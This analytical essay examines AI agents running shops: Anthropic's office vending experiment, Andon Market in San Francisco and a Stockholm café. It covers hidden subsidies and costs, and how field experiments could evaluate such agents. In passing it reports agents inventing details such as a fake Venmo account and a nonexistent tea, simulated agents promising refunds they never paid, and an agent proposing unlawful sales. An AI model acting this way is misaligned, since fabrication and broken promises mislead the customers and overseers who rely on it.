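Testing how well simulated scores predict real profits would require many more models than the office shops have used. By August 2025, Andon Labs had tried six in its machines. Even if it had a reliable real-world profit for each and found a correlation of 0.5 with their simulated scores, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Choosing a model for a shop by its simulated score could therefore work very well or be worse than choosing at random.

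## What subsidy and low stakes leave untested

Petersson said in June 2026 that he doubted humans could run the office shop much better than its agent did. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the agent can run a business, because other people took on many of the costs and risks that a business normally bears itself.

How much this matters depends on the shop's ecological validity, or how closely a test's conditions match those in which its result is meant to hold. The shop is an almost perfect test of whether an agent can sell things to Anthropic's staff from a fridge in their lunchroom, but a much weaker test of whether an agent could take over an independent vending company that pays for its own sites, drivers and repairs.

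A Latent Space host suggested a stricter standard, letting an agent run a business to make money rather than as a research experiment. Backlund replied that an agent could already manage an online shop, but that such shops are very unlikely to succeed whoever runs them. The office shop doesn't meet the host's standard because Anthropic set it up as an experiment.

### Who pays and who takes the risk

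| Feature | Office shop | Ordinary firm | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Anthropic provided the space | The firm pays rent or a share of its sales | Whether the shop paid anything |
| Labour | Andon Labs restocked for an hourly fee, and office staff and a reporter also helped | The firm pays wages | The fee, the hours, and whether the shop paid the other helpers |
| Model usage | Presumably Anthropic or Andon Labs paid | The firm pays the model's developer | Who paid, and how much |
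| Engineering | Andon Labs built and repaired the system | The firm pays engineers or a supplier | The hours and their cost |
| Theft | The shop lost the goods | The firm loses the goods and pays for locks or insurance | The value of what people took |
| Legal liability | Staff stopped some unlawful plans | The firm faces fines and lawsuits | Who would have been liable |
| Competition | Free drinks nearby, but no reported rival seller | Rivals copy products and cut prices | How many sales the free drinks cost |
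| Credit | The experimenters supplied the starting money | The firm pays interest and has to win its suppliers' trust | Any terms attached to the money |
| Closure | The experimenters decided when to stop | Owners or creditors can close the firm | Who covered any debts |

The published part of Claudius's prompt doesn't mention rent. Andon Labs's simulations charge a daily fee, so the simulated shops may have been stricter in this respect than the real office shop. At Andon Market, the public shop in San Francisco, the agent told Sherwood News that its margin has to cover the rent.

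Claudius had to pay for some labour. But in its December report, Anthropic thanks two of its employees for keeping the fridges in their offices stocked, and two others for advice on sales. An independent shop would have had to pay for this help or manage without it.

The building also protected the stock from theft. Lewis-Kraus describes security guards and a headquarters where outsiders could enter only two of the company's ten floors. An employee reported seeing colleagues take things without paying, but a machine at a bus stop would be exposed to far more potential thieves.

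The shops' customers were also unlikely to take them to court. To Vima reports that Claudius offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes in the newsroom, and gave away bottles of wine. A shop that supplied such things to the public would have to deal with licences and age checks. Lewis-Kraus also saw a bag of rotting potatoes among the goods at Anthropic, which a food inspector might have objected to.

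Credit is almost completely untested, partly because Claudius could collect customers' money before it ordered anything. The closest an agent came to borrowing was during a Happy Hour in one of Andon Labs' shops, when it offered $50 of future goods for $1 now. Andon Labs called this "effectively a loan with abysmal interest". The offer is discouraging, but one bad promotion is little evidence of how an agent would handle a bank loan.

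### A profit that disappears

Anthropic has not published the shop's full costs, or said which costs it deducted to get the weekly profits in its chart. VMFS USA, a supplier of AI vending machines, advises operators to subtract the cost of goods, card fees, the site's commission, AI fees, connectivity, theft, spoilage, restocking trips and the value of their own time. As a seller of the machines, VMFS has no obvious reason to exaggerate their running costs.

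The following statement applies most of that list to one week in an imaginary office shop. The figures are invented, except for the 10% commission, which is the rate in VMFS USA's example. The second column shows the same shop if its owner had 50 like it and split the engineering costs among them.

| Invented weekly figures | Agent, single shop | Agent, one of 50 shops | Human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
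| Sales | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of goods | −$300 | −$300 | −$300 |
| **Profit on goods** | **$200** | **$200** | **$200** |
| Commission to the site, 10% | −$50 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Card fees | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Theft and spoilage | −$15 | −$15 | −$15 |
| Restocking, 4 hours at $25 | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Model usage | −$60 | −$60 | $0 |
| Engineering, 2 hours at $100 | −$200 | −$4 | $0 |
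| Manager's time, 3 hours at $25 | $0 | $0 | −$75 |
| **Result** | **−$240** | **−$44** | **−$55** |

The single shop earns $200 on its goods, but the commission, card fees, losses and restocking come to $180, which leaves $20 to pay for management. Unless sales or margins improved, the shop would lose money under any manager who cost more than $20 a week, so the agent's decisions may not be to blame for the overall loss of $240.

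Full costs therefore show whether the business is profitable, but the choice between an agent and a person depends only on the costs that differ between them. With 50 shops, the agent loses $11 less per shop than the human manager. Half an hour of human help a week, at $25 an hour, would erase that advantage. Andon Labs reported "regular intervention" in 2025 but not how many hours it took, so readers can't make this comparison for the real shops.

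Using the model can cost a lot because an agent rereads its history each time it acts. Suppose it calls the model 2,000 times in a week and sends 30,000 tokens of history each time. The model then reads 60 million tokens, which would cost $60 at an invented price of $1 per million. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) describes research on programming in which agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chats about code did, and most of the cost came from what the model read. Developers can reduce the bill by caching, which means storing text the model has already processed so that reusing it costs less. The founders told Latent Space that their first simulation cost much more to run because it lacked caching.

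The statement also leaves out what the hosts got in return. Petersson said that one early selling point of the machines was that they encouraged an AI company's researchers to chat with their own model and so learn how it behaves in unusual conditions. Most of the AI labs that Andon Labs works with now have a machine. For such a company, $240 a week might be a cheap way to do research, but an accountancy firm would get only the snacks for that money.

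### Free drinks and scarce T-shirts

The office also made some things harder for Claudius. Claudius offered Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, so customers would buy it only if the free cans had run out, or perhaps for fun. It might have sold well at that price in an office with no free drinks and the nearest shop five minutes away. Poor sales of Coke Zero are therefore almost no evidence about whether an agent can sell soft drinks.

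Claudius didn't change course when a customer pointed this out, which is better evidence. If ten cans of Coke Zero took a month to sell while ten cartons of Chocomel would have sold in a week, the Coke was taking up space that could have earned about four times as much at the same profit per item. A good shopkeeper whose competitor next door gives its products away would sell things the competitor doesn't have. Customers' requests eventually moved the shop towards such products, such as metal cubes and custom clothes.

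Anthropic's office may have been an unusually easy place to sell merchandise. Lewis-Kraus writes that the company's concern for secrecy extended to a near-total ban on company-branded goods, which staff at other technology firms take for granted. Customers for Clothius's popular Anthropic stress ball may have had hardly anywhere else to get one, so it might not sell at such a high margin in a company that hands out free T-shirts and stress balls.

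Free space and helpful staff raised the shop's results, but free drinks and customers who enjoyed cheating it lowered them. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so the published profit can't be corrected for them.

### How low stakes change behaviour

When little is at stake, customers can treat the shop as a joke, and the operators can let mistakes happen. The newsroom let its PlayStation arrive and later returned it. Stern wrote that profits collapsed while morale soared, and Graham saw the failures as things to fix. Neither the newspaper nor Anthropic had much reason to prevent such a small loss.

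Low stakes may not have changed the agent's behaviour. Claudius had no savings to lose, but its prompt included a warning about bankruptcy. Models can respond strongly to stakes that exist only in text, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it tried to report a simulated $2 fee to the FBI. Claudius also learned of its stakes through text, so it probably gave away cubes because of its training and not because it knew Anthropic could afford the loss.

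Bankruptcy had little practical effect. The first shop never came close to $0. The newsroom shop went more than $1,000 into debt, and a newer version of Claudius then took over with a balance of $1,000. A real firm in that position would have had to persuade a lender or investor to rescue it.

The safety net also removed some difficult decisions. A business that is short of cash may have to choose between paying a supplier and paying its staff, and its owner may eventually have to close it. Even the simulation did not properly test the decision to close. The Claude model that complained to the FBI had already decided to stop trading, but Petersson told Latent Space that the simulation had no option for closing the business.

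### Failing an easy test and passing one

Anthropic called the shop "a good preliminary test" of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Starting with something this small makes sense because the first month cost the shop a little over $200, and an agent that invents delivery dates does much less harm selling chocolate milk than selling medicine.

An easy test can be very informative when an agent fails it. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an agent could run an ordinary business. If it could, it would pass an easy test 95% of the time, and if it couldn't, it would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises our estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. A failure lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

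This asymmetry depends on the test being easier than the real job. Suppose that, because of free drinks and people trying to trick the agent, a capable agent would pass only half the time and an incapable one 30% of the time. A failure would then lower our estimate of the probability that the agent is capable only from 50% to about 42%. A loss at the office shop is therefore weaker evidence against an agent than it would be if the shop were easy in every way.

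Individual mistakes can be more informative than the final balance because we can check whether the unusual conditions explain them. A persistent customer may explain a discount. But Claudius turned down $100 for a $15 six-pack without anyone tricking it, and it invented a Venmo account, which the free fridge does not explain. These mistakes support Anthropic's verdict in June 2025 that, if it were entering the office vending market, it would not hire Claudius, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7.

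### What carries over to an ordinary business

The skills that carry over best to an ordinary business are those that Anthropic or Andon Labs could check without the full pressure of running one. In phase two, Anthropic found that Claudius reliably sourced items and set reasonable prices when customers dealt with it in good faith. Finding a supplier on the web is much the same task whether or not the shop pays rent. Setting a price above the cost of the goods also carries over, but an ordinary firm would have to tell the agent about its other costs, and the agent would have to find customers willing to pay enough to cover them.

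Models that fell for sad stories in the office would probably also do so in ordinary shops, which have dishonest customers too. The amount lost can't be generalized to ordinary shops, because it depends on how often people try to deceive the agent. The profit can't be either, because nobody knows what would remain if the shop paid all its costs. The office experiment also provides little evidence of how an agent would negotiate a loan, respond to a rival's price cut or deal with a lawsuit.

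These gaps matter for Petersson's larger forecasts. Lichtenberg reports his rough estimate that AI is zero years from being able to run a vending machine company, two years from running something like Walmart, and five from running health care. In Lichtenberg's account, the differences come from regulation and physical unpredictability, not from the AI's intelligence. The office shop involves little of either, so even a perfect record there would only weakly support the two longer forecasts.

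Petersson advises large companies to let an AI agent run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one, to see where the agent fails. The agent would have real rents, contracts and debts to plan for, and the company could compare the agent's decisions with its managers' at little risk. But real customers would never see the agent's prices, so the company would not learn whether customers would pay them or could talk the agent into a discount.

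## Shops open to the public: what changed outside the office

Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public in April 2026, a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Running vending machines had become too easy for its agents, according to *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, a summary of the company's launch post. Both have a lease, employees and customers from outside the AI industry, so they test several things the office shop did not.

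### Andon Market

Andon Market opened on 10 April in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the founders signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a debit card for its $100,000 budget. Luna found contractors and painters, advertised for staff and interviewed the candidates. It chose to sell books, candles, prints and games.

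Luna was worse at routine work than at setting up the shop. SFist (2026) reports that it got the shop ready for opening day but forgot to schedule anyone to work there. It continued to have trouble with staff schedules and kept ordering candles. A rota has to be right every week, whereas fitting out a shop is a series of separate jobs that each come to an end. An agent that forgets the rota may get no reminder until nobody comes to open the shop.

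Luna told KTVU in April that it could turn a profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop had made no profit by mid-August, and Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, still described losses in September. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the loss for the early weeks at around $13,000. Sources instead says that Luna had spent about $13,000, in which case any sales would make the loss smaller.

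A rough calculation shows how hard Luna's task was. Suppose the two full-time workers cost $25 an hour each, or about $8,700 a month together, and the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods. With the rent, it would need sales of about $32,000 a month to break even. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week, so the new gift shop would have to average roughly $130 in sales an hour. A human manager would face the same bills, so the losses are weak evidence that Luna manages badly. The founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative.

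### One café, two headlines

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs told Mona to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, credits Mona with much of the setup, including arranging electricity and internet, advertising jobs on LinkedIn, opening accounts with wholesalers and getting a permit for outdoor seating.

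The café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, according to the Associated Press (2026), and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Gemini was "inexorably" driving the café out of business, according to the headline on Landymore's article of 12 May, but business had boomed according to a PYMNTS headline three days later.

Sales alone look fairly good for a new café. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* lists an early company figure of 44,000 kronor, a little over $4,000. The bank balance looks terrible, since more than $16,000 had gone, but much of the spending was on one-time setup. The balance also doesn't distinguish money spent on equipment that will last for years, such as an oven, from money spent on food that must be sold the same day.

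The café's balance fell by $16,000 while $5,700 came in, so if the takings went into the same account, the café had spent about $21,700. The published figures do not show how much of this was for setting up. The following table gives two invented splits between setup and other spending.

| | Mostly set-up | Mostly running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| Running costs | $5,700 | $15,700 |
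| Sales | $5,700 | $5,700 |
| Result without set-up costs | $0 | −$10,000 |

The café in the middle column already breaks even day to day, while the one in the right column is in serious trouble. Both would have had the same sales and bank balance in May.

Later results support the gloomier headline. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a visit in June, when a screen on the wall showed that 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, had shrunk to 18,486 kronor since 15 March. That 94% loss includes setup costs, because the count began about a month before the café opened. It is unclear why the starting sum was larger than the one reported in May. The café lost at most roughly $10,000 between the two reports if Andon Labs had added the difference of about $7,000 in the meantime, and at most about $3,300 if it had added nothing.

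By November, set-up costs could no longer explain the poor results. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café's total sales. In June, the café had only $1,700 left and was still losing money. It would normally have closed by November, so Andon Labs had very probably put in more money.

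### Mistakes that followed the agents out of the office

The two businesses differ from the office shops in almost every respect that could affect an agent's work.

| | Office shops, 2025 | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Office staff, who wrote to the agent | Passers-by and people curious about AI | Passers-by and people curious about AI |
| Perishables | Few | Few | Bread, pastries, fresh tomatoes |
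| Employees | None of its own | Shop workers chosen by Luna | Baristas chosen by Mona |
| Regulation | Staff stopped some unlawful plans | Andon Labs obtained the permits | Mona applied for permits |
| Model | Mostly Claude Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini, later GPT-5.5 |
| Sales | Over $14,000 from seven machines by August | Some | Over $5,700 in the first weeks |
| Profit | Steady at Anthropic from October | None by September 2026 | None by November 2026 |

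Some failures still resembled earlier ones. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon Labs, suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, leaving it without a record of what it had bought. Claudius had the same problem with its promises and policies in 2025.

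The bread is weaker evidence against Mona than the gloves. Suppose a café sells an average of nine sandwiches a day to people who decide independently. Daily sales will typically vary by about three in either direction (the square root of nine), which is a third of the average. For a café that sells 100 a day, the typical variation is only a tenth. Any manager of a small café will therefore throw food away or run out fairly often. Some other orders were also less silly than they sound. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, which would last a café with 40 customers a day about five months at one napkin each.

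Mona also had a poor understanding of the café it managed. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, but they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It then ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches because fresh ones were going off. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

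Mona showed the same weakness when it applied for an outdoor seating permit. It sent the Swedish police a sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. The objection in that title is a good one, because officials and suppliers had not volunteered for an experiment, and the café's accounts leave out the time they spent on Mona's mistakes. The Anthropic employees who wrote to Claudius at least knew they were dealing with an AI.

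By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista whom Mona had hired, told Nextgov/FCW that the earlier version was relaxed, while the newer one checked stock down to the box and asked whether staff had tried to sell customers more. His account is useful because he worked under both models in the same café. But the money had also nearly run out, with $1,700 left, so the closer checking may have been a response to the shortage rather than an effect of the new model.

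Despite the closer attention, most of the menu was unavailable on the day of the visit, and Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, though the driver had no key or door code. The article does not date these two mistakes, so either model may have made them.

The agents were forgetful whether they ran on Claude or Gemini, so a fault in one developer's model is unlikely to be the cause. The scaffold is a more likely cause, because Andon Labs built the memory for all of these agents. If a shop using another company's memory system kept losing track of its orders in the same way, that would suggest the problem lies in the models.

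Like Claudius, Luna made things up. Moneywise recounts an interview in which Luna told NBC why a certain brand of tea suited the shop, although the shop sells no tea. Luna emailed a correction within minutes and admitted that it tended to invent plausible details "under conversational pressure". This was an improvement on Claudius, which explained one invention with another, but ordinary customers may not get such a correction.

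### Fewer demands for discounts

Claudius lost most of its early reputation by letting customers talk it into discounts, but the accounts of the public businesses contain very little about this failure. One visitor to Andon Market persuaded Luna to give them a free sweatshirt in exchange for a video, but Luna refused a reporter who tried something similar, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. The first deal might have been sensible, since a sweatshirt costs a shop perhaps $20 and a popular video could bring in more.

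Newer models are probably harder to persuade, but the change of setting alone would have reduced discounts. Anthropic employees could message Claudius from their desks and see in the same channel what it had conceded to others. A customer at Andon Market picks up a candle with a price on it and meets a human attendant. Most people do not haggle in such a shop, and anyone who wants to must first find a way to reach the manager. Attempts to talk the agent into a discount have therefore almost certainly become less frequent, but nobody has published how many there were or what share succeeded. Luna's calls and emails contain part of that record, which would help estimate how much fraud costs an ordinary shop.

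Some of the pressure also seems to have moved from customers to promoters and staff. Promoters approach Mona with offers. It accepts some of them, and it took a loss on one event for exposure. At Andon Market, an employee tested what Luna would allow.

### Working for an agent

Both agents made reasonable hiring choices. About 30 people applied for the job that Mona gave to Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years. Some of the applicants Mona turned down had doctorates. Applicants could read in the first line of the advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring, so those who applied did not mind that. An agent might find it harder to recruit people who do.

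Managing the staff went less smoothly. In August 2026, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no step that affected the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

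The worker's lateness had left the shop closed for hours at a time, according to Barmann, who cites the company's post about the dismissal. The same worker had asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, but the worker bought them anyway. On another occasion, Luna told the worker to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. After the worker left, Luna hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

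People had a large part in this decision. They noticed that Luna was not enforcing its policy, pointed it to the policy and chose when to ask about the worker's future. A manager asked that question by its owners, just after rereading the rules on lateness, can easily guess what answer they expect. Barmann also felt that they had led Luna to its decision. Andon Labs could test this by asking copies of the agent the same question about an invented worker who was late for two shifts out of 23. If the copies also recommended dismissal, the question would have influenced the decision more than the worker's attendance record did.

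Without the intervention, the worker would probably have stayed. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the case did not show an AI manager to be more ruthless. He had named Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, among those that engaged in misconduct in the company's simulation. The same model evidently could cheat simulated businesses and put up with a real employee for months. The two records do not directly conflict, because the simulated vending business has no employees, and some of Luna's apparent patience was due to a missing handbook.

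He is more worried about later models, which developers increasingly train to be ruthless in pursuing goals. His concern is reasonable, since agents in simulations promised refunds and never paid them, but one dismissal under an older model is not evidence for or against it.

An agent has a different kind of power over employees than over customers. Luna can watch its staff through the security cameras, and Moneywise reports that Luna tightened the handbook's phone rule after seeing an employee on a phone during a slow period. Customers annoyed by Claudius could always walk away from the fridge. An SFist headline from April also accused Luna of paying female employees less. With so few workers, a difference in pay may reflect experience or hours. Finding out whether Luna treats women worse would take many more hires, or many trial offers to invented candidates.

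Because Andon Labs employs the staff, no agent can stop anyone's wages. Fortune notes that the company added "For now" after its promise about livelihoods. Fortune also reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, which is encouraging about conditions there, although a human employer was responsible for them.

The safeguard is right, but it removes some of the hardest tests of a manager. Fewer than ten purchases a day don't cover a barista's wages, and an ordinary owner would have to cut hours, lay somebody off or close. Nobody knows how Mona would choose or whether it would tell the staff in time for them to find other work. The worker in San Francisco might also have behaved differently if the agent alone had decided whether to pay them. Schäfer describes the employees as content despite the shop's losses, but people may like a lenient boss when somebody else guarantees their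 wages. Andon Labs could safely learn something about these decisions by having the agent write down each month what it would do about pay and hours, without carrying out those decisions.

### Customers who come to see the AI

The Washington Times (2026) reports that the company has described the café as a "controlled experiment". The phrase is fair if it means that people keep watch and limit the damage, but the café is not a controlled experiment in the research sense, because nearly everything differs between it and the office shop. The café used two other developers' models and sold coffee and sandwiches in a Swedish city with plenty of other cafés. Anyone blaming the model for the café's losses would also have to rule out the trade and the city, since a human manager in the same premises might also have failed.

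Publicity also complicates the results because it is part of these shops' appeal. Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of *The New York Times* and offers visitors free coffee. A human who opened a gift shop with the same candles would hardly have received such coverage. Some of the people it attracts buy nothing, and Axios quotes the store's lead attendant as saying the staff were not pushing sales. The publicity charge against Andon Labs therefore also affects how to interpret the shop's finances, since even a profit would not show that an agent can run a shop without press coverage.

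Luna made much the same point in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website from its thirteenth day, writing that curiosity brings people in once but would not sustain a three-year lease. It also reported growing revenue, a book club and consignment deals, in which a shop pays the maker only after an item sells. If the deals are real, local artists trusted an agent with their stock, a form of credit Claudius never had to earn. But Luna also described a tea it did not sell, so the artists would be a better source on the deals.

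The café seems to have lost customers as curiosity about the AI wore off. If it took its first $5,700 over about 25 days, it averaged about $230 a day. At $6 per purchase, which is an invented figure, that would be about 38 purchases a day in spring, compared with fewer than ten on most days in November. Few neighbourhood cafés lose three quarters of their customers in their first half-year. The empty counter that Nextgov/FCW found in June may also have driven regular customers away, and some of the early sales came from events, so the spring average probably overstates the café's ordinary trade. A record of repeat visits would help to distinguish customers who lost interest in the AI from those who came for the food.

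## What field experiments in economics and management offer

Project Vend cannot separate the effects of a new model, an AI manager and a new rule because it did not randomly assign these changes to shops or weeks. Economists have run randomized experiments inside working businesses for decades, sometimes with very few sites. An office shop could use several of their designs.

### Where the office shop fits

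*Field Experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) argues that a field experiment is more than a laboratory experiment with less control. It classifies experiments into four types, which *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) restates. All four assign the treatment (the change under study) at random, but they differ in who takes part, how natural the setting is and whether participants know about the study. The last column of the table below gives an invented office-shop example of each.

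| Type | Participants | Setting | Do they know? | Office-shop version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Usually students | Artificial | Yes | Students haggle with an agent for tokens |
| Artefactual field | People from the market under study | Artificial | Yes | Office workers haggle for tokens |
| Framed field | People from the market under study | Natural | Yes | Office workers buy real snacks in a known experiment |
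| Natural field | People from the market under study | Natural | No | Office workers buy real snacks and know of no study |

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a natural field experiment in which 70,000 applicants for real jobs were randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer.

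Project Vend most closely resembles a framed field experiment. Its customers spent their own money in their own workplace and knew they were taking part in an experiment. But the engineers decided when to make each change, so the project lacks the random assignment that all four types share.

In List's model of how awareness of a study changes behaviour, a person weighs up

(1 − ψ) × π + ψ × M

where π is the ordinary gain from a choice and M is its moral or social value. The weight on M, ψ, rises when people know that researchers are studying them. In most experiments this presumably makes people behave better. At Anthropic, though, a clever trick could amuse colleagues, so M may have rewarded talking Claudius out of a free cube. An AI manager would have more bad deals to refuse there than in an ordinary office, and would probably look more useful.

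### Trials in working businesses

The trial that most resembles the second phase of Project Vend took place in Indian textile factories. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and found that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. According to J-PAL's summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, 11 of the 17 firms near Mumbai were in the treatment group. Consultants spent a month in the plants of both groups, assessing management and setting up measures of output, quality and stock. Only the treatment plants then got four months of help with 38 practices, such as analysing defects every day. The researchers estimated that this help raised profit by about $325,000 a year per plant.

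The comparison plants also got the new measures, so better record-keeping alone cannot explain the difference. An office trial should likewise have the same inventory system in every shop before it begins.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) used permutation tests, which work even with a sample as small as its 17 firms. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 of the 17 firms for treatment, and a computer can calculate the difference between the chosen firms and the rest for each one. If fewer than 5% of the choices give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

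The trial introduced all 38 practices together, however, so it shows that the package worked but not which practices mattered. Similarly, if Anthropic had always introduced Seymour Cash together with a better model, random assignment would not have shown whether Seymour was useful.

When Bloom and colleagues returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but their adoption rate was still about 20 percentage points higher than that of the comparison plants. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all between firms. Shops in different companies would therefore make better comparisons than two shops in one company, where staff and engineers can carry a good idea from one to the other.

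Customer service provides closer evidence about AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that gave its support workers an AI assistant at different times, so they could compare workers who had it with those still waiting. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the arrangement as a real-time collaboration between the workers and a chatbot. Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026) notes that the gains were largest for novices. This kind of comparison is fair only if the order in which workers get the assistant is unrelated to their performance. If a manager starts with the struggling teams, regression to the mean will make the assistant look better than it is.

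*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week experiment in early 2024 at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The experiment included 5,940 new customer-service workers, some of whom got an AI assistant at random. The workers handled about 2.56 million chats.

In August 2024 the company tested an agent that dealt with customers itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* that 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the agent and took over when it failed, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The agent made chats shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle. Its supervisors also gave more attention to the chats it never touched. Across all chats, service became faster and its quality did not change much.

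Looking only at the agent's own chats would have made the system seem worse than it was. An AI manager could similarly free Claudius to look after its customers, or waste its time, so a trial should measure the whole shop's profit, not just the deals the manager reviews. It should also record when people step in, because Wang and colleagues found that human help preserved quality when the agent faced a technical problem it couldn't solve, but did much less when customers were already frustrated.

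### Project Deal

Anthropic has itself assigned models at random, though not in the shop. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee got a budget of $100 and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in Slack without consulting anyone.

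Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants did not learn until after a survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, whose deals they would carry out.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, with Opus selling in one and Haiku in the other. Opus got $3.64 more per item on average, which is a lot when the median price was $12. People hardly noticed the difference. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce.

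The two extra deals do not show that people would trade more if everyone had Opus. The agents were competing for the same goods, so an Opus agent may have won deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. In the real market, where everyone had Opus, the agents made 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199.

Anthropic also concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions people gave their agents. But it assigned only the models at random, and people chose their own instructions. Those who asked for aggressive bargaining also set asking prices about $26 higher, so the groups differed in more than their instructions. Anthropic adjusted for the asking prices, but assigning the bargaining styles at random too would have given stronger evidence.

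Project Deal shows that random assignment is practical in the same office with the same kind of staff. The shop could not copy that design directly, because a customer who had bought a drink from one copy of Claudius would not want three more from other copies.

### Four designs and their weak points

Besides random assignment, List requires that one unit's treatment not affect another's outcome, that every unit get the treatment assigned to it, and that researchers measure every outcome. An office shop can violate all three conditions, because customers compare deals in Slack, a helpful employee can overrule the agent, and theft leaves gaps in the records.

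A switchback design switches a whole shop between set-ups over time, in random order. It suits customers who talk to each other, because they all get the same set-up at once. Its main problem is carry-over, such as the unsold cubes and promises that one set-up leaves to the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how carry-over affects the length of a trial when the influence of the past fades steadily. To halve its error, a standard switchback has to run eight times as long, compared with four times if there were no carry-over. Ignoring the data from a rest period just after each switch brings the figure back close to four.

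A switchback can also look more informative than it is. A shop that sells 500 items in eight weeks but changes its set-up only once has just two assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that the number of observations alone is a poor guide to whether a trial can detect an effect, and *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) similarly links precision to the number of assignments. Switching more often gives more assignments but leaves less time for the effects of the previous set-up to fade. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution where this carry-over is heavy, the system is changing rapidly or switching is expensive, though switching an AI manager on and off costs little.

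A customer database is harder to remove, because the agent will have used it to make promises and choose suppliers. A staggered introduction suits this kind of change. Every shop eventually gets the database, in random order, and the shops still waiting serve as the comparison. The main threat is that the waiting shops get some of the benefit early. If the shops share stock, for example, one shop's good supplier records may lead to cheaper goods in the others, and customers of every shop would hear about the new service through a shared chat channel. Four shops also allow only 24 possible orders, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

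Factorial tests measure the effects of two changes at once by trying every combination. *Field experiments in economics* (Levitt and List, 2009) describes one on eBay, in which researchers sold matched CDs and Xbox games with high or low shipping costs and high or low minimum bids. An office version could compare shops with an AI manager, a rule about researching prices, both or neither. Every week would provide information about both changes. The test would also show whether the manager adds anything once the rule is in place, but detecting such an interaction takes about four times as much data as detecting a main effect of the same size. The main threat is leakage between the combinations. If one shop's research finds a cheap supplier and the shops share notes or stock, shops without the rule also benefit, and the rule appears to have no effect.

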